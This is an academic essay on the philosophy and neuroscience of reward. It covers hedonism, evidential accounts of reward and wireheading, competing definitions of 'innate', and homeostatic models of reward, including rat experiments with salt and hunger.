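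*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) draws a related distinction about pleasure. According to inferential hedonism, people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can want other things for their own sake, but such a desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure. On this second view, a father can want his daughter to be happy without seeking any pleasure of his own, but he would eventually lose that desire if her happiness stopped pleasing him.

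The pleasure can come from imagination. A monk may want sex all his life and never have it, and Garson suggests that the desire survives because he enjoys thinking about it. Someone may enjoy imagining revenge while knowing that taking it would be unpleasant.

Garson's argument against inferential hedonism comes from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection could have made parents look after their children by making them care about the children directly, or by making them want pleasure and believe that childcare provides it. The second design has an extra part that can fail, since a parent who stopped believing that childcare was pleasant would stop looking after the children. Stephen Stich replied that this belief might be so fixed that no evidence could change it. Garson answers that a design with more parts is still slightly less reliable, and that small differences matter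 over evolutionary time. The argument is suggestive at best, because evolution often produces designs that are not the most reliable.

For the other half of the view, Garson relies on work by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, a rat drank sugar water and became sick hours later, but still sought out sugar water afterwards. It lost interest only when it tasted the drink again and immediately felt sick. The nausea changed what the rat wanted, although avoiding nausea had not been its goal. Garson accepts Sripada's observation that inferential hedonism could explain this result too, so the case for reinforcement hedonism also depends on the evolutionary argument.

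If Garson is right, the case for reductionism is much weaker, because people can learn to love through pleasure without loving for the sake of pleasure. But pleasure then plays only one of the two roles that reward has in the theory.

### Reward as evidence

In De Font-Reaulx's view, evidentialism, the mind tries to maximize a hidden quantity called basic value, and innate reward signals are evidence about how much of it there is. The view is modeled on perception. Light from a tree produces a signal on the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, a sweet taste helps the brain estimate how good a food is, and the person wants the good food.

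Formally, a hidden parameter θ (theta) determines the basic value of each step, written u_θ(s, a, s′). The agent never observes θ. It receives an observation, o, whose probability depends on θ, and uses Bayes' rule to revise its credence b in each possible θ:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent then values each option by averaging over the possible values of θ, weighted by its credences.

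Suppose an unfamiliar fruit has a basic value of either +1 or −1. The agent assumes that good fruit tastes sweet 80% of the time and bad fruit 30% of the time.

| What the agent has learned | Credence that the fruit is good | Estimated basic value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0 |
| It tasted sweet once | 0.727 | 0.455 |
| It tasted sweet twice | 0.877 | 0.753 |
| Someone had dipped both pieces in syrup | 0.5 | 0 |

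The last row gives de Font-Reaulx's answer to wireheading. Syrup makes any fruit taste sweet, so the taste is no longer evidence about the fruit, and the agent ignores it as people ignore an optical illusion once they understand it. A reward button would have the same effect on reward in general, so the agent would ignore that too. Evidentialism also allows reflection to change values directly. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less without having taken a bite.

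An agent can manage without Bayes' rule by putting the signal in the place of r in the temporal-difference rule. If it stores a separate value for each state, its values will approach the correct ones as long as the signal is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Here θ* is the true value of θ. Random errors cancel out over many trials, but systematic errors do not. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value depends on healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 1 and a signal of 0.4, and a donut has a basic value of −0.5 and a signal of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, after fifty of each the agent values the apple at 0.398 and the donut at 0.995, and more donuts will only bring the donut's value closer to 1.

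This simpler learner can't guard against wireheading either, because it treats every signal as accurate. Only an agent that represents where its signals come from can discount the false ones. People seem to treat some signals as accurate and discount others, which would explain why they get hooked on their phones and can also decide to put them away.

### What fixes the hidden quantity

Evidentialism still includes an innate reward function in Butlin's sense, because unlearned signals drive learning. But it drops the claim that this function contains a person's most fundamental values, because the signals are only evidence about a separate target. De Font-Reaulx presents ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the signal and the target are the same.

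It is hard to say what makes one value of θ the true one. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is whatever quantity drives motivation in proportion to its size, and that nothing in the world has to correspond to it. If someone tries to maximize holiness, for example, we can explain everything they do even if nothing is holy.

This explains Kurt's behavior, but it gives us no way to determine when a signal is misleading. The sugar signal was misleading because healthy eating was the example's stipulated target. If nothing made health the target for a real person, we could equally say that sweetness was the target and the calorie label was misleading.

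In *On Valence*, Carruthers argues that the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling represents adaptive value. On this view, sugar misleads people because sweetness no longer tracks what is good for survival and reproduction. But the view also implies that a couple who are happy with their decision not to have children are wrong about what they are ultimately after, which is hard to believe.

The agent in the fruit calculation had to assume that sweetness was a sign of good fruit. Had it assumed instead that good fruit tastes sweet 30% of the time and bad fruit 80%, the same two tastes would have brought its estimate down to −0.753. It could not learn which assumption was right from any number of further tastes. Something unlearned must therefore connect the signals to basic value, and that connection plays much of the role that an innate reward function played before. Evidentialism gives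 a better account of why people resist wireheading, but their goals still depend on what they start with.

### Values in the way people divide up their options

All of these accounts locate a person's values in quantities, such as rewards, learned values or estimates of basic value. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some values are in the list of possibilities to which these quantities apply. Before choosing, a person has to divide an endless range of possible actions and outcomes into a manageable number of options. Someone planning a day off might ask "work or relax?" or "stay in or go out?", and which question they ask may change what they do.

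Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. She no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still thinks of days as beginning at sunset. According to Aronowitz, Masha is ambivalent, because the categories she thinks in preserve part of her old way of valuing things.

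Another example is Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. Windows with visible coatings kill far fewer birds. The numbers below are invented but follow Aronowitz's description.

| Bird deaths per year | Clear | Visibly coated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pane | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Double-pane | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 9.5 | 1.5 | |

Hamza sorts windows by the number of panes, so he asks for double-pane and may get the kind that kills nine birds a year. If he had sorted them by coating, the same concern for birds would have led him to a window that kills one or two. Hamza knows about coatings but doesn't sort by them when he plans.

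A defender of the standard view would say that Hamza's categories are tools, and that he has chosen bad ones. In some agents, categories are clearly just tools. A designer who builds one robot to trim a hedge maze and another to find the way out will give the first a map that includes the height of the hedges and the second a simple floor plan. Each map depends on the robot's goal but adds nothing to that goal.

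Aronowitz replies that people's categories do not merely reflect their current rewards, because habit, language and upbringing also shape them in ways those rewards cannot predict. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

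This is convincing about where categories come from, but less so about whether they are values. A French speaker who notices a turn doesn't care about turns. The difference might show in how people respond to correction. If Hamza switches to sorting by coating as soon as a friend suggests it, his old category was just a bad tool. If he keeps drifting back to the number of panes, it is more plausible that he cares less about birds than he says.

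If Aronowitz is right, Butlin's claim that people learn all their other values from an innate reward function is too simple. Masha may have learned her categories through reward, but she could also have picked them up just by living in a home where everyone used them. A third character, Zaid, starts to notice what matters to birds only because he spends time with a brother who loves them, and this gives him a reason to care about birds himself. So far, the argument rests mainly on imagined cases. Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for people's former values in the way they now divide up their choices, though people who have left a religion would be good subjects for one.

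## What "innate" and "psychologically primitive" mean

Butlin calls reward functions innate to exclude learned values from them, and for that purpose "innate" need only mean "not learned". But philosophers have argued for decades about whether "innate" requires something more. In *Innateness and the sciences*, Mameli and Bateson examine many possible definitions and find none entirely satisfactory.

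Five cases show where the definitions come apart:

1. A newborn likes sweet tastes.
2. Sex becomes rewarding to a teenager at puberty.
3. A rat works for a light that used to come before food.
4. A brain lesion leaves a man with a liking for loud music, which he used to hate.
5. Repeated use of a drug changes how rewarding a woman finds it.

### What "innate" does not mean

An innate trait need not be present at birth. Mameli and Bateson point out that people usually think of much sexual and parental behavior as innate, although it appears only in adulthood. Newborns can also have learned preferences, because learning begins in the womb.

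Innate traits can also change. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, gives the example of bitter tastes, which people innately dislike but can learn to enjoy. For an adult who loves black coffee, the bitterness may still produce a slightly negative reward, which the learned value of coffee outweighs. Or learning may have changed the reward that the taste produces, in which case the enjoyment is not innate, although the original dislike was.

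Whether a trait is innate is also a separate question from whether everyone has it. Almost everyone believes that water is wet, but they learned it. A rare genetic disorder can give someone an unlearned trait that nobody around them has. Two people could therefore have different innate reward functions.

Finally, no trait comes from genes alone. Human limbs are a standard example of something innate, but they may not form normally if the mother takes the drug thalidomide during pregnancy. There is also no obvious way to say how much of a trait is due to genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) follows the philosopher Elliott Sober in holding that if you are six feet tall, it makes no sense to ask how many of those feet came from your genes. *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* argues that genetic causation is neither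 necessary nor sufficient for innateness. *Conceived This Way* uses recent work on causation to measure how much different causes contribute to a trait, and defines a trait as innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin caused it. On that definition, a reward could be partly innate.

### No psychological explanation

Psychologists often explain one fact about a mind by another. For example, a man avoids dogs because he remembers being bitten by one. Such explanations have to stop somewhere, and the philosophers Fiona Cowie and Richard Samuels used this to define innateness in an account called primitivism.

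In Samuels's 2002 version, a mental trait is psychologically primitive if some correct psychological theory refers to it but no correct psychological theory explains how the person came to have it. Even a complete psychology would lack such an explanation, though biologists might still have one. To a first approximation, innate traits are the psychologically primitive ones.

The newborn's liking for sweetness seems to be psychologically primitive. It helps explain what the baby later learns to want, and its own origin looks like a matter for geneticists and embryologists. The rat's interest in the light isn't primitive, because conditioning explains it.

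Brain damage poses a problem for this definition. Damage to particular areas can make someone believe that they are dead (Cotard's delusion) or that an impostor has replaced their spouse (Capgras syndrome). These beliefs are psychologically primitive, because the person did not reach them from other mental states, but they are obviously not innate. The same is true of knowledge of Latin gained from an imaginary pill that rearranges brain chemistry, and of the man's sudden liking for loud music.

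It is hard to say which earlier events belong to the process that produced a trait. Gross and Rey, in *Innateness*, consider whether psychology might play some part even in the case of Phineas Gage, a 19th-century railway worker whose personality changed when an explosion drove an iron rod through his frontal lobes. Years of learning had already shaped his mind, so perhaps that learning helps to explain the personality he ended up with. But Gage also had the accident only because he had learned to work with gunpowder, and that hardly makes his new personality a product of learning.

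Samuels instead repaired the definition by adding a condition. A trait is innate only if it is psychologically primitive and the person would acquire it in the normal course of development. Strokes, iron rods and Latin pills are not part of normal development, so their effects no longer count as innate.

### The trouble with "normal"

Samuels did not define "normal", and defining it as "common" gives strange results. Fewer than 10% of bees receive the diet that turns a larva into a queen, yet becoming a queen is not a developmental abnormality. Mameli and Bateson also imagine that everyone starts taking Prozac. Taking it would then be normal, and the euphoria it produced would count as innate. By this definition, if every adult took a drug that dulled the pleasure of food, the dulled response would also become part of the innate human reward function.

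In *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, Ritchie discusses a more realistic problem case from the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, which is depression. Depression is fairly common among teenagers and may have only a biochemical explanation, so it could be both primitive and normal, but few people would call it innate.

Another option is to define normal environments as those in which an organism has more offspring. But surgery that changed someone's personality might lead to more children, and the new personality still wouldn't be innate.

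If innateness is to be a scientific matter, "normal" also shouldn't mean "good for the person". Children with the genetic disorder PKU develop an intellectual disability unless they follow a strict diet. The disability is innate if only an ordinary diet counts as normal, but not having it is innate if only the special diet does. We want these children to follow the special diet, but that doesn't make it the normal one.

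Samuels replied that almost every science relies on some idea of normal conditions without spelling it out. Ritchie has some sympathy with this, since autism researchers routinely compare autistic people with "neurotypical" people. The reply shows that scientists can legitimately use the word "normal", but it doesn't help with teenage depression, where we need to know which conditions count as normal.

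### Processes with few possible results

A different approach defines innateness by how reliably a trait develops. In the simplest version, a trait is innate if the organism would develop it in a wide range of environments. This definition seems too broad, because it would count as innate both the belief that water is wet and a common gut bacterium that people swallow with their food and water.

Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, therefore add a condition about how the trait comes about. On their account, a trait is innate to the extent that

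1. the organism would develop it across the range of normal environments, and
2. the immediate cause of its development is a closed process.

A closed process has few possible results, whatever the environment. The process that lays out the human body is very closed. An extreme environment might stop legs from growing, but it would almost never produce a third leg or put one in the wrong place. Learning is very open, since it can produce countless different beliefs depending on what happens to the learner. Many processes fall in between. For instance, exercise and diet affect how much muscle people have in their arms, but only within limits.

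A trait has to meet both conditions to be innate. In many reptiles, the temperature of the egg helps determine whether the animal becomes male or female. This process is closed because it has only a few possible results, but a given animal's sex is not innate, because a different temperature would have changed it.

On this account, the man's liking for loud music is not innate, because it would not develop across normal environments. We therefore don't have to decide whether brain damage is a psychological process. But the account relies on the word "normal", and Mallon and Weinberg accept that its exact meaning is unsettled.

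Gross and Rey object that some forms of learning are closed too. Some parasites, for example, imprint on a host early in life, normally the same type of host every time. Imprinting looks like learning, but the view they object to would count the parasite's preference as innate, because a closed process produces it in all normal environments.

It is also unclear what counts as a process. If "the process that produced the belief that water is wet, and nothing else" were a real process, it would be closed and the belief would be innate. Mallon and Weinberg answer that a real process needs some identity apart from its results, such as an evolved function or a distinct physical mechanism. This rules out contrived processes like that one, but Byrnes's predictor, which learns to set off an innate alarm at the thought of a spider, is harder to classify. The predictor is open if we describe it as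 a mechanism for finding whichever patterns predict a signal, but closed if we describe it as a mechanism that evolved to connect spiders with alarm. Whether the negative reward from thinking about spiders is innate would then depend on which description we choose.

### Simply unlearned

Ritchie defends the simplest account, which is that "innate" means "not learned", and Carruthers adopts it too. The usual complaint is that "learned" is no clearer than "innate". Some researchers use "learning" only for the testing of hypotheses, and others for any change in the brain that results from perception. Ritchie answers that we don't need a complete theory of learning, only some conditions that all learning has to meet:

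- **Input:** the process receives input that comes from the environment.
- **Rule:** the process follows some rule for generalizing from the information in that input.

The rule can be anything from deliberate reasoning to the strengthening of a connection between two neurons. Conditioning meets both requirements, so the rat's interest in the light is learned. Ritchie also includes evaluative conditioning, in which a person comes to like something because it keeps appearing with something they already like.

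A process can fail either condition. Early in mammalian development, spontaneous bursts of activity in the retina help sort the connections between the eyes and the brain into layers, with one eye to each layer. The sorting follows a learning rule that strengthens connections between cells that are active together. But the activity starts inside the animal, so the sorting is not learning by Ritchie's standard. In *Xenopus* tadpoles, the retina produces no such waves and visual experience guides most of the organization of these connections, so the tadpoles may largely learn to see with two eyes.

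The rule condition excludes triggering, in which an experience starts a trait's development but contains too little information to explain the result. Mameli and Bateson describe songbirds that learn their species' song and have to hear it to sing it. They also describe songbirds that need to hear a song only as a trigger, so any song will do.

If hormones alone make sex rewarding at puberty, the environment contributes nothing, so the reward is unlearned. It is also unlearned if some experience is necessary but only as a trigger. Some cases may be harder to classify. Mallard ducklings recognize the adult call of their species better if they heard their own calls while still in the egg, although their calls are quite different from the adult one. It is hard to say whether they learned anything from that experience. Carruthers also warns that separating learning from maturation is currently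 extremely difficult, especially when the maturation itself depends on experience.

The account seems to have the same problem with brain damage as primitivism, because a delusion caused by a lesion isn't learned and so would count as innate. Ritchie replies that questions about innateness arise in a particular context. When researchers ask whether a child's grasp of grammar is innate, they want to know whether the child learned it or whether it is part of what the child uses to learn. Lesions aren't among the answers they are considering, so the definition doesn't need to exclude them.

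This is a good reply in the debate about grammar, but it is less helpful with reward functions. Anyone who describes the reward function of the man with the lesion has to decide whether to include loud music, and there is a good case for doing so. If loud music now produces a reward signal, he will learn from it as he learns from food, and may come to value a particular bar or a new set of friends. Butlin wanted "innate" to exclude values that come from learning, and the man's liking for loud music wasn't learned. It sounds odd to call a liking caused by a lesion "innate", which is a reason to prefer the word "unlearned".

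### Whether to drop the word

The philosopher Paul Griffiths thinks that scientists should stop using "innate" altogether. In Griffiths's view, the word mixes three ideas:

- **Fixity:** the trait develops in the same way across a wide range of environments.
- **Universality:** all normal members of the species have it.
- **Adaptation:** natural selection produced it for some purpose.

"Innate" can mean that a trait is an adaptation, that it is universal in a species, or that it develops whatever the environment, but traits often have one of these properties without the others. Becoming a queen is an adaptation in bees, but it depends on diet and few bees do it. A genetic disorder can develop whatever the environment without being universal or useful. Griffiths attributes the habit of treating these properties as one to a natural but mistaken belief that each species has a hidden essence,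 which makes its members what they are supposed to be. This habit can lead someone who has shown that a trait is universal to call it innate and then assume, without further evidence, that nothing can change it.

Griffiths and colleagues tested how people use the word "innate" by describing the songs of various birds and asking whether each song was innate. People were more likely to say yes if every male sang the same song, and also if the song didn't depend on what a bird heard when young. These two effects were independent. Whether the song had a function made little difference.

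Samuels (2016), in *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry*, replies that the experiments show only half of what Griffiths needs. People may call a trait innate for several reasons, just as geologists use several tests to identify a mineral. The mistake would be to infer that a trait called innate has some other property that nobody has checked, and the experiments didn't test whether people make that inference.

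Samuels and Joshua Knobe ran experiments with more worrying results. They told 60 students about a bird that needs four hours of sunlight before it can navigate by the sun. Some read that the bird uses this time to learn how the sun moves, and others that the light activates a region of its brain. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the ability was innate was 4.7 among students who read that the bird learned it and 5.1 among the others, which was not a significant difference.

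Moral judgments did affect the answers. In another story, ordinary breast milk gave a baby with a rare genetic condition either extraordinary mathematical ability or a severe disability. People rated the ability as more innate than the disability (4.7 to 3.3), although the cause was the same. In a later online study of 6,549 people, including 1,506 researchers, the gap was smaller (4.56 to 3.90). It shrank further (4.62 to 4.33) when people saw both versions together and had to consider whether the difference mattered. Researchers answered much as the other participants did.

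People use the word "innate" loosely, but more consistently when they stop to think. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, argues that so many leading researchers could hardly be relying on a confused concept. This argument is weak, because scientists have relied on confused concepts before. Cain argues more convincingly that we can ask what is innate without a settled definition, just as we can ask what people know without a settled definition of knowledge. This works for sweetness and the rat's light, but for lesions and drugs the answer depends on the definition.

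Carruthers's response to Griffiths is the most useful for discussing reward. If "innate" just means "unlearned", then fixity, universality and adaptation are each evidence that a trait is innate, especially when they occur together, but they are not part of the word's meaning.

Some of what Griffiths worries about happens in writing about reward. De Font-Reaulx calls the view that reward consists of innately determined signals "nativism", and describes the signal as "a stable scalar" that responds to fixed stimuli. But an unlearned signal need not be stable, since hormones could change it at puberty without any learning.

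### The five cases compared

These philosophers mostly did not discuss rewards, so the table applies their definitions to the five cases. The last column replaces "innate" with Griffiths's three questions.

| | Primitive and normal | Closed process, normal environments | Unlearned | Fixed, universal, an adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn's liking for sweetness | Innate | Innate | Innate | Probably all three |
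| Sexual reward from puberty | Innate if hormones alone produce it | Innate as far as it develops in all normal environments | Innate if learning doesn't produce it | Widespread and an adaptation, but perhaps not fully fixed |
| Light that a rat works for | Not innate | Not innate | Not innate | None of them |
| Liking that a lesion produces | Not innate, but only because it is abnormal | Not innate | Unlearned, though Ritchie's account sets such cases aside | None of them |
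| Reward that a drug has changed | Not innate, unless drug use becomes normal | Not innate | Unlearned if the change is purely chemical, learned if it comes from conditioning | None of them |

The accounts agree about the newborn and the rat. The dispute over whether the light becomes a reward in itself or only has a stored value doesn't depend on what "innate" means, because the rat's interest in the light is learned either way. On puberty, the accounts differ mainly in what evidence they require. A general response to sex may be innate on all of them, while attraction to a particular kind of person may not be.

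The definitions differ most in cases involving lesions and drugs. Suppose a drug has changed the woman's brain chemically, so that the drug now produces a larger reward signal and food a smaller one. If "innate" means "unlearned", her reward function has changed. If it also requires normal development, her reward function is still the one she would have had without the drug.

The unlearned account better explains her behavior, because she learns from the signals her brain produces now. But Butlin also asked whether an AI system should promote people's reward functions. On the unlearned account, a system that did so might supply her with the drug. The normal-development account would avoid this, but only by judging which of her rewards count according to an idea of how people are supposed to be. If we want to protect her from the drug, it would be clearer to say that some unlearned rewards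 are bad for people than to build that judgment into the word "innate".

### Whether computing a reward is psychological

Primitivism also needs a way to separate psychological explanations from other kinds, and explanations of reward signals are borderline cases. Byrnes's formula for social reward, for example, explains a reward by a computation. Carruthers asks whether explanations of this kind are psychological, and sees no principled way to decide. The same problem arises for models in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. Psychologists routinely use these models, but the idea comes from the way activity builds up in groups of neurons.

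According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Samuels thinks a psychological explanation has to apply to the whole organism, not just a part of it. By that test, a computation in the brainstem is not psychological. But dopamine neurons are also only a part of the organism, so the prediction errors they signal would not be psychological either. If those errors fully explain how people come to value things, the values would be psychologically primitive, and those people normally acquire would be innate. Ritchie makes the same objection more generally, arguing that if the correct theory of learning turned out to be neuroscientific, everything we learn would be primitive.

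Activity in the developing retina produces layers in the brain by a rule that a computer could run. If all computation is psychological, these layers have a psychological explanation and are not innate. Samuels can avoid both results by listing conditioning, perception and inference as psychological and leaving out the retinal activity. But then his account relies on a list of ways to learn, and it is hard to see what it adds to "not learned".

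Whatever we decide about computation, there are two claims here that are easy to confuse:

- The person did not learn the disposition to find something rewarding.
- Nothing in psychology explains how that disposition works.

Butlin's definition requires only that the person did not learn the disposition. Primitivism also concerns how a trait arose, not how it works. Carruthers's example of the Saharan desert ant shows the difference. The ant wanders across the sand until it finds food, then heads almost straight back to its nest. It tracks every turn by the position of the sun and estimates how far it has walked from the number of its steps. This explains in detail how the ant's ability works, in terms of information and computation, but the ant did not have to learn to do the calculation. Similarly, if Byrnes's formula is right, it would explain how a social reward works without showing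 that anyone learned it.

The reverse is also possible. People learn to ride a bicycle, but some of what keeps them upright may have only a physiological explanation.

A theory can also treat something as given when it is not innate. Gross and Rey suggest that each system in the body has its own starting point. The immunologist Niels Jerne, for example, proposed that people have all their antibodies before they meet the diseases those antibodies fight, which would make the antibodies primitive for the immune system. A system's starting point need not come first in a person's life, so Gross and Rey add that something people have learned should not count as innate, whatever system it belongs to. The same caution applies to the standard theory of reinforcement learning, which takes the reward signal as given. A researcher who models a 40-year-old's choices can enter the taste of coffee as a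 positive reward and predict those choices well, even if that person learned to like it in their twenties.

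## Rewards that depend on the state of the body

The same food is rewarding to a hungry animal and not to a full one, so a model that treats the taste of food as a fixed reward soon goes wrong. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the neuroscientist Kent Berridge lists similar cases: warmth feels better to someone who is cold, and nasty seawater becomes a rewarding taste for an animal that is short of sodium. These cases don't by themselves count against an innate reward function, because a fixed function can take the state of the body as an input. The question is whether animals are born with this dependence or have to learn it.

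### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the dependence a mathematical form. They describe the body by a set of quantities, such as temperature and blood glucose, each with an ideal level called its set point. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

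Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that shape the curve. An outcome that changes the quantities by K gives a reward equal to the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that energy is the only quantity, its set point is 10, n is 4 and m is 2. Drive is then the squared distance from 10. Two units of food give these rewards:

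| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The food is five times as rewarding at level 4 as at level 8, and eating it is punishing for an animal already at its set point.

The same formula predicts that animals will avoid risk. At level 4, two certain units are worth 20, but an even chance of four units or nothing is worth only 16 on average. The formula also predicts that one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal at level 4 is also 8 units short of water, the reward for two units of food drops from 20 to about 7.5, because thirst makes up most of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs interfere with each other, as when hunger inhibits sexual behavior. Juechems and Summerfield use a similar formula for the goals people set themselves,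 replacing distance from a set point with distance from a goal.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximizes this kind of reward keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided it discounts the future. Without discounting, every rise in drive cancels against a later fall, so nearly starving and then recovering would earn the same total reward as never going hungry. The additions canceled in a similar way in the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell.

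### What the model treats as innate

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the innate part of reward is the body's set points and the drive function, not a list of good things. Food is rewarding only because of its effect on the body. They suggest that evolution sets the values of the set points (h*) and the drive function's exponents (n and m).

The model revives a theory by the psychologist Clark Hull that was dominant in the 1940s and 1950s but later drew criticism. Critics pointed out that people work for money, which doesn't reduce any bodily need. Reinforcement learning easily explains this, since money can have a learned value. They also noted that animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, they learned to counteract the drop. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth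 day, their temperature rose above normal. In the new model, the animals learn this response because it prevents a larger deviation later.

A third objection was that food injected into a vein reduces hunger but isn't rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin reply that digestion is too slow, so the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how a food will change the body's state. The reward becomes D(H) − D(H + K̂), where K̂ is the estimate. This fits an experiment in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key when the water went into the mouth, but not when it went into the stomach through a tube. In a related test, birds that got water by both routes stopped after the same total amount, however it was divided between the two. These results suggest that reward depends on the estimated effect of the water and thirst on the amount received.

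Keramati and Gutkin allow that either learning or evolution could supply the estimate. If evolution did, then animals inherit something like "sweet things contain energy" along with their set points, and part of the list of good things is innate after all. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin also add a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for eating it, which in effect puts tasty food on the list. A person then keeps eating past the set point until the rise in drive from another bite outweighs T.

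### A repulsive lever becomes attractive

Laboratory rats normally never run short of sodium, so experimenters can test how they respond to a need they haven't had before. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with a small tube that led into the mouth. Each time after one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them.

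After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the far wall. The experimenters then injected drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had only ever found the salt water disgusting. Their behavior towards the other two levers did not change. When salt water followed the lever later that day, the rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for sugar. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, without having tasted such strong salt again.

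Learned values alone have trouble explaining this. Suppose the salt water had counted as −1, so that the lever's value was close to −1. Even if the taste counted as +1 from the moment the drugs took effect, a temporal-difference learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would have to taste it seven times before the lever's value rose above zero. The rats did not have to taste it again. The learner could instead keep a separate value for "lever while short of sodium", but that value would start at 0, which would make the rats indifferent, and they were eager. A model-based learner that remembered how bad the salt water was would also avoid the lever.

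The homeostatic formula can explain the change if the rats had learned that the lever predicts salt and then worked out the reward from their current state. If the set point for sodium is 10, four units of salt give a reward of −16 to a rat whose sodium level is 10 and +32 to a rat whose level is 4.

Robinson and Berridge instead add log κ to the remembered reward, where κ (kappa) reflects the current state of the body and brain. Normally κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the lever keeps its bad value. If the remembered reward is −1 and a sodium shortage raises κ to 7.4, log κ is 2 and the total is +1. But a general increase in κ would have made the third lever attractive too. Something must therefore connect the shortage with salt in particular, and the rats had no obvious chance to learn that connection.

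The reward signal seems to change along with the behavior. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with enough sodium tasted salt, their dopamine neurons fired below the usual rate. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes suggests another possible explanation, that the rats could have learned while growing up that salt is good when they were short of sodium. They may sometimes have been slightly short of it, and their feed was probably a little salty. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation. It would require a large generalization from mildly salty feed to water saltier than the sea, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

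### Pressing for food after a meal

Experiments with hunger seem to support the opposite conclusion. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, describe an experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had earlier eaten the same pellets while full. After training, Balleine let some rats eat as much as they liked and then tested them with no pellets available. Of these fed rats, those that had never eaten the pellets while full pressed as much as rats that were still hungry. Only those that had eaten them while full pressed less.

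In a later replication, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats got this experience after learning to press the lever. It again reduced their pressing, though the size of the effect depended on how much training they had received.

Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with thirst. They trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavored drink. Before training, half the rats had tried the drink while thirsty and half when they had plenty of water. The table gives presses in the final test, without the drink, as a percentage of those in the last training session.

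| | Tested while thirsty | Tested with plenty of water |
|---|---|---|
| Had first tried the drink while thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Had first tried the drink with plenty of water | 66% | 40% |

Each group had only eight rats, so the exact percentages mean little, but the group at 40% pressed reliably less than the others.

The rats had to learn to expect less from the pellets when full, but the experiment did not test whether they also had to learn the drop in reward itself. Eating pellets on a full stomach could teach a rat that they are worth less only if they gave less reward at that moment. Another result from Lopez and colleagues suggests that the rats did not have to learn that drop. When the lever delivered the drink again, rats with plenty of water pressed less than thirsty ones, relative to their training, whether or not they had tried the drink in that condition before. In the theory's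 terms, r already depended on the state of the body, but the rats had to update V through experience.

The salt experiment is harder to fit into this account, because the rats' behavior towards the lever changed without any such experience. Balleine's experiment offers a clue, because one of the rats' behaviors changed with their hunger while another did not. To get a pellet, a rat had to press a lever and then open a flap. According to a review that Byrnes quotes, rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but did not go through the flap.

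Byrnes suggests that the difference is partly due to timing. The steering subsystem, which he thinks computes innate rewards, has information about the state of the body. But it gets information about upcoming events only from learned predictors, which respond strongly only to things that are about to happen. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt water followed at once, whereas a rat that presses for food still has to walk to the flap and open it. Its pressing therefore depends more on learned value, which can guide behavior longer before a reward arrives but contains no information about a bodily state that the rat has never experienced with that food.

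Byrnes illustrates this with a story that Anthony Dickinson tells about a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine, and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth.

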